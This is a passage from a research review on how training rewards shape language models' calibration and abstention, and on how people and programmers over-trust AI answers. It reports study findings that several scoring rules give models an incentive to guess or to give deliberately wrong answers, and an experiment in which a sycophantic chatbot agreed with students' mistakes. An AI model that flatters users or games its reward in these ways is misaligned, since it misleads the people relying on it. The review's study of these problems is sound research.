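| Cohere 7B, mathematics | 76% → 79% | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.64 → 0.50 |
| Cohere 30B, mathematics | 75% → 83% | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.61 → 0.53 |

In the first row, the ECE after training equals the share of wrong answers (37%), as it would if the model always claimed to be certain. The same is true of the third row, where 21% of answers were wrong. The Qwen model's ECE fell because its accuracy rose towards the near-certainty it was already expressing. The effect on discrimination was more consistent. After training, none of the four models' stated confidence was much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so it created no incentive to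 state less than 100%.

Calibration worsened on subjects the training did not cover. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the smaller Cohere model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 to 0.61.

### Questions that have no answer

A reward for correct final answers might also weaken a model's tendency to notice that a question has no answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbstentionBench* with 20 sets of questions, containing over 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Some have false premises or concern things that nobody knows. In three sets covering mathematics and science, they made questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question, so a problem about a shop's stock might become "How many apples are left?" They measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained,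 counting a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where the extra training had improved accuracy. The models often invented missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers.

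These two models, s1.1 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, learned to reason by imitating examples written by other models, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards. A more direct test used Tülu 3, whose developers published a version after each stage of its training. The early stages improved abstention in most categories, though not on questions with missing information. The final stage, which used verifiable rewards, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for right answers interferes with the handling of uncertain questions. The choice of training problems, which all had answers to check, could also explain the drop, and comparing the stages does not separate the two causes.

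Longer reasoning made s1.1 more accurate, but its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematical problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The grading was also imperfect, since the small model that judged which responses were abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the 24% figure should not be applied to current systems.

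Later work suggests that models fail to abstain partly because they do not use information they already have when they reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that a reasoning model's internal state indicates whether a problem is solvable, even when the model goes on to answer an unsolvable one. This fits the finding of Kirichenko and colleagues that both kinds of model abstained more often when given a simple instruction describing when to do so.

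### Rewards that include abstention

Developers can build the penalty for wrong answers directly into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual reward as 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL sets λ to 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of λ, which takes a lot of compute when users want different thresholds.

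A scoring rule can also fix the penalty and vary the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount *r* for "I don't know". The model should then answer only when its confidence is above (1 + *r*)/2, which is 75% when *r* is 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user specifies a risk level *t* and an abstention earns 2*t* − 1. Substituting this for *r* gives a confidence threshold of *t*, so one model could in principle serve every user.

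Some rewards for abstention still encourage guessing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses different rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. This penalty is meant to prevent needless refusals, but it makes abstaining worse than answering wrongly. Even a model with no chance of solving a problem does better by guessing unless the problem is at least 50% likely to be unanswerable. Such training may help with problems that lack necessary information, but it would not teach a model to admit that it cannot prove a difficult theorem that is true.

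Penalties for wrong answers can also stop a model from improving during training. Suppose a model initially solves only 20% of its problems and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Abstaining earns more than most of its attempts, so it learns to abstain more often. Once every attempt in a group is an abstention, all receive the same reward and GRPO provides no learning signal, even if the model could have learned to solve the problems with practice. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a caveat to the programme of Kalai and colleagues, whose arithmetic identifies the best behaviour under a scoring rule but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

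### Rewards for accurate probabilities

Damani and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by having the model always answer and also state a probability *q* that the answer is right. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of that probability from the usual reward for correctness. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

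$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

An answer given with complete certainty earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a stated probability of zero earns 0.

To see what this encourages, suppose that an answer really has probability *p* of being right. With probability *p* the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)², and with probability 1 − *p* it is −*q*². The average is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

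Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability, which earns *p*² on average. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns an average of 0.36, 90% earns 0.27 and 100% earns 0.20. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. Giving a deliberately wrong answer and accurately rating it at zero earns nothing.

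That last property depends on how correctness and calibration are weighted. If the squared error counted double, an accurately rated answer would score 2*p*² − *p* on average. At *p* = 0.25 this is −0.125, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence rating of zero would score higher, at 0. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* argues that correctness should carry more weight than calibration. With the equal weights of RLCR, deliberately wrong answers don't score higher, but the incentive to improve is weak on hard problems, where raising the chance of success from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 to the average reward.

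The form of the penalty matters too. The logarithmic score also rewards accurate probabilities, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If it replaced the squared error, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and stated that probability, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would again do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a probability of zero, which would earn 0.

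RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03, from 0.37 with correctness-only training. In mathematics it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, while accuracy hardly changed (72.7% against 72.9%). The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, adding this discussion to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model without the discussion had an ECE of 0.09.

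A second model trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were right matched RLCR's ECE in mathematics and had a better AUROC, at 0.78. But RLCR needed only one model and was better calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, where its ECE was 0.25 and the separate predictor's was 0.33. An ECE of 0.25 is still large, and on these subjects the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

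### Confidence before and after reasoning

In CALIBER, the model first states the probability that it will solve the problem, then reasons and answers, then states the probability that its answer is correct. The model attempts each problem several times during training. The first probability is compared with the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second with the outcome of the attempt in which it was stated. If the model solves a problem in three of eight attempts, the target for the first probability is 37.5% in all eight, while the target for the second is 100% in the three correct attempts and 0% in the other five.

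Finlay and colleagues compared this method with correctness-only training and with RLCR, using the confidence stated after the answer. The table gives ECE for the smaller model, which they trained only on mathematics. TriviaQA covers general trivia, and SimpleQA covers obscure facts.

| Training reward | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
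| RLCR | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| CALIBER | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Accuracy in mathematics was about one point lower than with correctness-only training. For the larger model, CALIBER's ECE in mathematics was 0.022 and RLCR's was 0.029, so the second estimate added little there. The mathematics results also make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best version of each model and to report its score. They did not use the other three sets to choose versions, so those results are better evidence.

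They also swapped the two targets, so that the early estimate learned from the single outcome and the late one from the success rate. This barely changed the smaller model's calibration in mathematics, but it raised ECE on the other three sets for both models. On those sets, reasoning moved the smaller model's confidence slightly in the right direction, raising it by an average of 5 points when the answer was right and lowering it by almost 4 when it was wrong.

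Calibration learned in mathematics therefore carries over partly to other subjects. The transfer was limited on SimpleQA, where the smaller model answered only 5% of the questions correctly and still had an ECE of 0.30. For someone reading a proof, transfer to harder mathematics matters more. The training problems had numerical answers that a program could check, and Finlay and colleagues selected ones that another small model solved up to 70% of the time. Neither they nor Damani and colleagues tested confidence in written proofs or in programs.

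### What developers and users want

Developers' written rules call for different behavior from what test scores reward. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The defaults in its first version, since superseded, included "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) note that the Spec sets defaults on honesty and factuality, and they introduce tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

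Such a rule can affect a model only if it is used in training or testing. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more honesty tests will achieve much while the main benchmarks still give no points for "I don't know", because a model that improves on the honesty tests will lose points on those benchmarks. They therefore want the penalties added to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench.

Users may not welcome the change either. A model that abstains below 75% confidence withholds many answers that would have been right, and a competitor that guesses may look more capable. The evidence on this is indirect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct. *KARL* (2026), another method for training abstention, describes the balance between usefulness and fewer false answers as underexplored.

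How confident a model should be before it answers also depends on how easily the user can check the answer. A programmer who can test a suggestion in a few seconds may want to see one with a 40% chance of working, while a mathematician who would need a week to check a proof may not want one with less than a 90% chance of being correct. Both can decide for themselves if the model states a probability that is accurate for their kind of problem.

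## How people judge answers they cannot check

Many people who ask a model a hard question could not check the answer however long they had. They have to judge it by its fluency, its length, how sure it sounds, and whether it includes a step-by-step explanation. These cues help only if right answers have them more often than wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that people checking models' answers to difficult questions, including addition problems, often overlooked errors. Other experiments have examined which cues mislead people and whether presenting answers differently would help.

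### Length and wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The 301 participants, all US residents, each judged 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as world history and physics, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Most of these questions test knowledge rather than mathematical reasoning.

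The table compares the readers' estimates with the models' confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The last column gives the results for explanations whose wording matched that confidence.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, usual explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
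| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o (small) | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o (small) | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, readers were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions probably contributed to this. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence evenly, which gave the trivia set more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of that set right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did on the set.

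A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons at all, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging them. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. (Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was.)

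The wording also strongly affected readers' estimates, which were lowest for answers that began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". For the last column of the table, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so no group of readers received a full set of matched explanations. They also chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to give good results on the same data, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for readers of GPT-3.5's answers was 0.65 and the ECE was 0.20, which is still better than with the usual explanations.

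Matched wording helped readers judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, because readers who are warned that an answer is doubtful still do not know the right one. The warning is more useful to someone who can leave the question open or ask an expert. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Readers who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better at judging the model's answers in it.

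### Explanations of mathematics and science problems

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment closer to mathematics, using problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

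The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's written working, called a *reasoning trace*, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, which a second model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was right. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

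| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
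| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but in their own figures false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. However, the other groups had the same background, so if the difference is real, the explanations must have reduced false trust.

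The figures for reasoning traces do not fit the conclusion either. Compared with the answer alone, traces raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and did not change the acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw traces judged answers correctly as often as people who saw two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations fit the conclusion better, because they raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but they also raised the acceptance of right answers by 14 points.

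Most of these differences are small for an experiment of this size. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 7 points, even before allowing for each person having judged several answers. With two-sided explanations, people accepted wrong answers 7 points less often than with the answer alone, and false trust was 6 points lower, but chance could easily produce either difference. The 15-point effect of traces on right answers is about twice its standard error, so it is one of the better-supported differences in the table. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that people found the task hard. Every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, and none judged correctly much more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

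Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they said they could not, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 47% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw a one-sided explanation, 57% for a two-sided one and 59% for a reasoning trace. False trust on these problems was also lowest with traces. Two-sided explanations did best only when participants thought they might solve the problem given more time. These subgroups are smaller still, but their results give no reason to prefer two-sided explanations for readers who cannot check the answer at all.

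Participants also rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and reasoning traces only 57% of the time, although only the traces were written while the model was working toward its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they did not, they accepted it only 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Their judgments were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful because they rejected most of those answers, and most of those answers were wrong.

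Other evidence also suggests that explanations can persuade people without informing them. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. The effect may be weaker in mathematics, where a reader can sometimes spot a bad step without being able to solve the problem, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

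### Wrong advice on reasoning puzzles

People also accept wrong answers that they could have checked. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which anyone can confirm by adding the prices.

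Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, the 359 participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to reach the same wrong answer by themselves. Accuracy is a better measure. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% when its advice was right and 32% when its advice was wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. Access to wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, and the drop was probably larger among people who read the advice.

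In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy but did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, but in the second, test scores had no clear relation to following the chatbot.

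Having a chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone. It was not significantly lower among those who happened to receive more wrong advice. In a third experiment, people reported their confidence after each puzzle, and it did not differ significantly between puzzles with right and wrong advice. A user's confidence in an answer with AI help is therefore weak evidence that the AI was right.

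### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly, but not whether they would rather have left a question blank. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these questions because the study's model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. The questions test general knowledge, and nobody can work out the answers by reasoning.

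In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI advice | AI advice | No AI advice, with payments | AI advice, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
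| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, participants had to request the advice. In the last one, the advice appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results, and the effect was about the same.

Without payments, people with AI advice answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it. The share of right answers would not have fallen if people had used the advice only for questions they would otherwise have left blank, so some must have given up answers that were right, or that they would have got right on their own. In Experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and advice raised the average from 30 to 76.

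With these payments, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%. In experiment 3, people with payments but no advice got 27% right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, losing about half a cent per question. Those with advice got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing about 6 cents per question, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Little money was at stake, and people might have been more careful if they could have lost more. The questions were also unusual. GPT-5.5 and other recent models often answered them correctly, except for the hardest one, so the experiments show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often they receive it. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect in any subject where a model readily gives a confident answer. That is plausible for mathematics, but a person with a maths problem can try to follow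 the model's argument, while someone who has forgotten the colour of a shirt in a film has nothing to check.

### Judging one's own performance

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve logic questions from the American law school admission test with the help of a language model and then estimate their own scores. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that participants could earn extra money for accurate estimates.

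*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants. In the first, AI raised scores by about 3 points, and participants overestimated their scores by about 4. The test had 20 questions, according to WBUR (2026), so the overestimate was about a fifth of the maximum score. WBUR describes the 3-point gain as relative to people who did not use AI, but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes it as relative to a "normative baseline", which suggests typical scores on the test rather than a control group.

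People often overestimate their scores without AI too, so the 4 points do not measure the harm AI does. The people with the lowest scores usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. The more distinctive result is that this pattern weakened or disappeared among AI users. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests this is because a beginner with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the quality of the work no longer indicates how much the person understands.

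Learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they will not have in the test, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026). It cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it, and did not notice the decline. Such students may also have missed the practice they would need to catch the model's mistakes.

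### What helps, and what it costs in right answers

A change that makes readers more sceptical can also make them reject right answers. When Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw only the answer. But many chatbots already show an explanation or some of their reasoning. Compared with reasoning traces, two-sided explanations reduced the acceptance of both wrong and right answers by 7 points each.

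Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that the differences are real and that people would behave the same way with a model that gets 90 of 100 answers right. Readers of reasoning traces would accept 67.5 right answers and 5.4 wrong ones, while readers of two-sided explanations would accept 60.9 right answers and 4.7 wrong ones. Readers of two-sided explanations would therefore reject about nine more right answers for every additional wrong one they avoided, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one. That might be true for a dose of medicine, but probably not for a homework answer.

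Hedged wording has a similar drawback. If a model writes "I am not sure" whenever its internal confidence is low, readers will trust its wrong answers less, but also its low-confidence right answers. With an AUROC of 0.75, GPT-3.5 could give many such right answers. Steyvers and colleagues asked for probabilities rather than decisions to accept or reject, so their results do not show how many right answers readers would have rejected.

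Visible inconsistencies are a more promising cue, because a reader can notice that an explanation contradicts itself without knowing the subject. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which also used general-knowledge questions, inconsistencies and links to sources each reduced reliance on wrong answers. But a wrong proof may be consistent apart from one false step, which leaves the reader without this cue. Palod and colleagues also cite a comparison by Bo and colleagues of several interventions, in which people relied less on wrong advice but did not get better at judging when to rely on the model.

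The clearest improvement came in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants. Some of them received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The first two rows of the table cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Outcome | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
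| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved it when the advice was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved it when the advice was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, people rejected wrong advice twice as often and followed right advice slightly more often. However, payment and feedback helped people at least as much when they had no chatbot. Participants had become better at the puzzles, perhaps because they tried harder or learned to expect a trick. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 19 points, compared with 12 points without payment and feedback.

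The puzzle experiment does not separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues used payment without feedback, and in their third experiment it raised the share of right answers among people with AI advice only from 11% to 16%. They could not measure how much right advice people would have rejected, because almost all of the advice was wrong. Feedback may therefore have accounted for much of the effect in the puzzle experiment, but it requires someone who already knows the answers. A teacher can give students practice with feedback on old exam problems, but someone who asks a model a new question usually finds out much later, if at all, whether the answer was right.

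## How programmers come to accept wrong code

A programmer can usually find out within seconds whether a model's code runs. Running it exposes many mistakes, but not those that don't affect the example the programmer tries. The programmer can also read the code or its explanation and test it more thoroughly before deciding whether to keep, repair or discard it, but these checks take time and people skip some of them. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, a plan for an interview study, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which developers avoided the effort of understanding code when their priority was to finish a task.

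### Reading the code or its explanation

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% contained misinformation, so they chose a ChatGPT answer containing misinformation in about 27% of all comparisons. They overlooked much of the misinformation. Interviews suggested that the answers' polite language, textbook style and thoroughness had made participants less wary.

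The 77% figure does not show that errors made an answer more attractive. If most of ChatGPT's answers contained some misinformation, most of the preferred ones would too, even if people chose at random. An answer with a false statement may also contain working code. The figure is for a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how often current models are wrong. The reasons people gave for their preferences are less likely to be out of date, since readers in later experiments also put more confidence in longer explanations.

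People who can't program can judge code only by its explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the shortcomings in eight AI analyses of a television company's sales data. Llama 3.1 70B had written and run the code, but participants saw only a description of its method and results. The researchers made sure each description matched the code and excluded errors that only a programmer could see. Every analysis still had at least one flaw, and many of the flaws could be noticed without technical knowledge.

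A highlighted note with each task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and that some would be hard to notice. They had to restate the method in their own words before judging it, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Even so, they did not reliably find any of the flaws, and each of the ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the gain in sales from choosing the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although they worked in marketing. Participants were better at spotting faulty statements than omissions.

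The study shows that people told to distrust an answer and paid to find its faults can still miss serious ones. It can't show how much difference the warning made, because every participant received it. It also can't show whether the warning would make people reject good work, because every analysis was flawed.

In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu tried to make the AI's decisions easier to see. When they presented the method as separate steps, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price. Only four of nine noticed this when each step also came with two alternatives. The alternatives seemed to help on four of the other tasks, where people who saw them found the most flaws, but the groups were too small to show which format is better.

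### Running and testing it

Programmers often rely on running the code more than on reading it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 written accounts from scientists and other researchers, most of them at American universities. Each account, written in the summer of 2025, described one recent programming task done with AI and how the writer had decided the result was acceptable.

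| Check the respondent described | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used unit tests or a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |

These shares are probably too low, because O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only if the respondent mentioned it. Someone who described looking at a chart must have run the code that drew it, but is counted only in the row for plots. About 29% of respondents said they regularly used unit tests in their programming, so some may have tested AI code without saying so. Still, few respondents mentioned tests when they explained in their own words why they had accepted a result.

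Running code catches some kinds of error much better than others. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers, who found most errors easy to identify and syntax errors the easiest. The hard ones arose when the model had misunderstood the request, made an assumption without confirming it, or left out an unusual case. For example, a model's function for calculating delivery charges may give the right charge for the three orders the programmer tries and the wrong one for an order with a discount, without producing an error message. O'Brien and colleagues point out a further difficulty for researchers, who often write code to explore data or simulate something they cannot observe, and so don't know in advance what a correct result looks like.

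Security flaws are hard to notice because an insecure program can do everything its author asked. Gao and colleagues cite an early study in which about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, contained vulnerabilities. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Assistants have changed a lot since 2022, so the experiment is poor evidence of how secure AI-assisted code is now. But it still shows how a flaw can escape checking, since someone who believes the code is secure has little reason to look for one.

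In more recent work, O'Brien and colleagues also found no reliable connection between programmers' confidence in their own evaluation and the checks they described. That confidence was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task alone. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, and experienced programmers trusted themselves more, but both groups described much the same checks. A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found a similar difference. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* reports that 60% of developers with one or two years of experience thought the AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years.

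### Repairing it with the same assistant

When code doesn't work, many people ask the assistant that wrote it for help, and often suggest a cause. If they are wrong, a sycophantic assistant may agree with them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this sycophancy on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two programs that trained a model to sort data into two classes. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each.

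Each student used a different chatbot for each program, and the researchers varied which chatbot came first and which program it was used for. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions, which another model had inferred from the conversation. The researchers instructed one chatbot to go along with the student's beliefs, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

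The researchers scored each repaired program on new data and measured how far the student had closed the gap between the faulty version and a fully corrected one. Students closed an average of 49% of the gap with the corrective chatbot. The average with the agreeable one was 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students brought similar proportions of mistaken ideas to both chatbots and relied on them about equally often. But they spent 47% of their working time over-relying on the agreeable chatbot, for example by adding irrelevant code after it endorsed a mistaken idea, compared with 3% for the corrective one.

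The programs displayed their performance scores, so students could see whether a change had helped, but they could not tell from a poor score which of their ideas was wrong. One student took the agreeable chatbot's confirmation as a sign of being on the right track, then spent several exchanges trying to fix errors in code unrelated to the real problem. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

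Only seven of the 24 students described a difference in agreeableness between the chatbots, and on average the students rated both as equally helpful and reliable. However, they thought they had improved the program more with the corrective chatbot. Some attributed this difference to how they had phrased their questions.

The study's design made the difference between the two chatbots larger than it would be in ordinary use. A real assistant does not receive a list of the user's misconceptions, so it would correct fewer of them than the corrective chatbot did. The researchers also had students write down their theories before they began, because in trials the two chatbots had behaved alike when people only asked what was wrong with the code. Asking that open question before offering a theory may therefore be an easy precaution for users. Correction can still fail, as it did when one student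 dismissed the corrective chatbot's accurate warning and rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

Over a longer project, repeated repairs can leave people with a program they no longer understand. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak et al., 2026) followed 43 software engineering students who built a web application in teams over a semester. Some let AI make design decisions and then write code they could not evaluate. When that code failed, they had to rely on AI even more. The evidence comes from surveys and group discussions, so it describes how this happens but not how often. Students who regained control had AI work in small steps they could test, and edited its plans before it wrote any code. They also said relaxed deadlines and some teaching on how to work with AI had helped.

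A programmer can produce a working program without fully understanding it. Cassee and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten advanced students changed an unfamiliar program. AI enabled some students who only moderately understood the program to finish a task that comparable students without AI did not finish.

### What developers say about trust and checking

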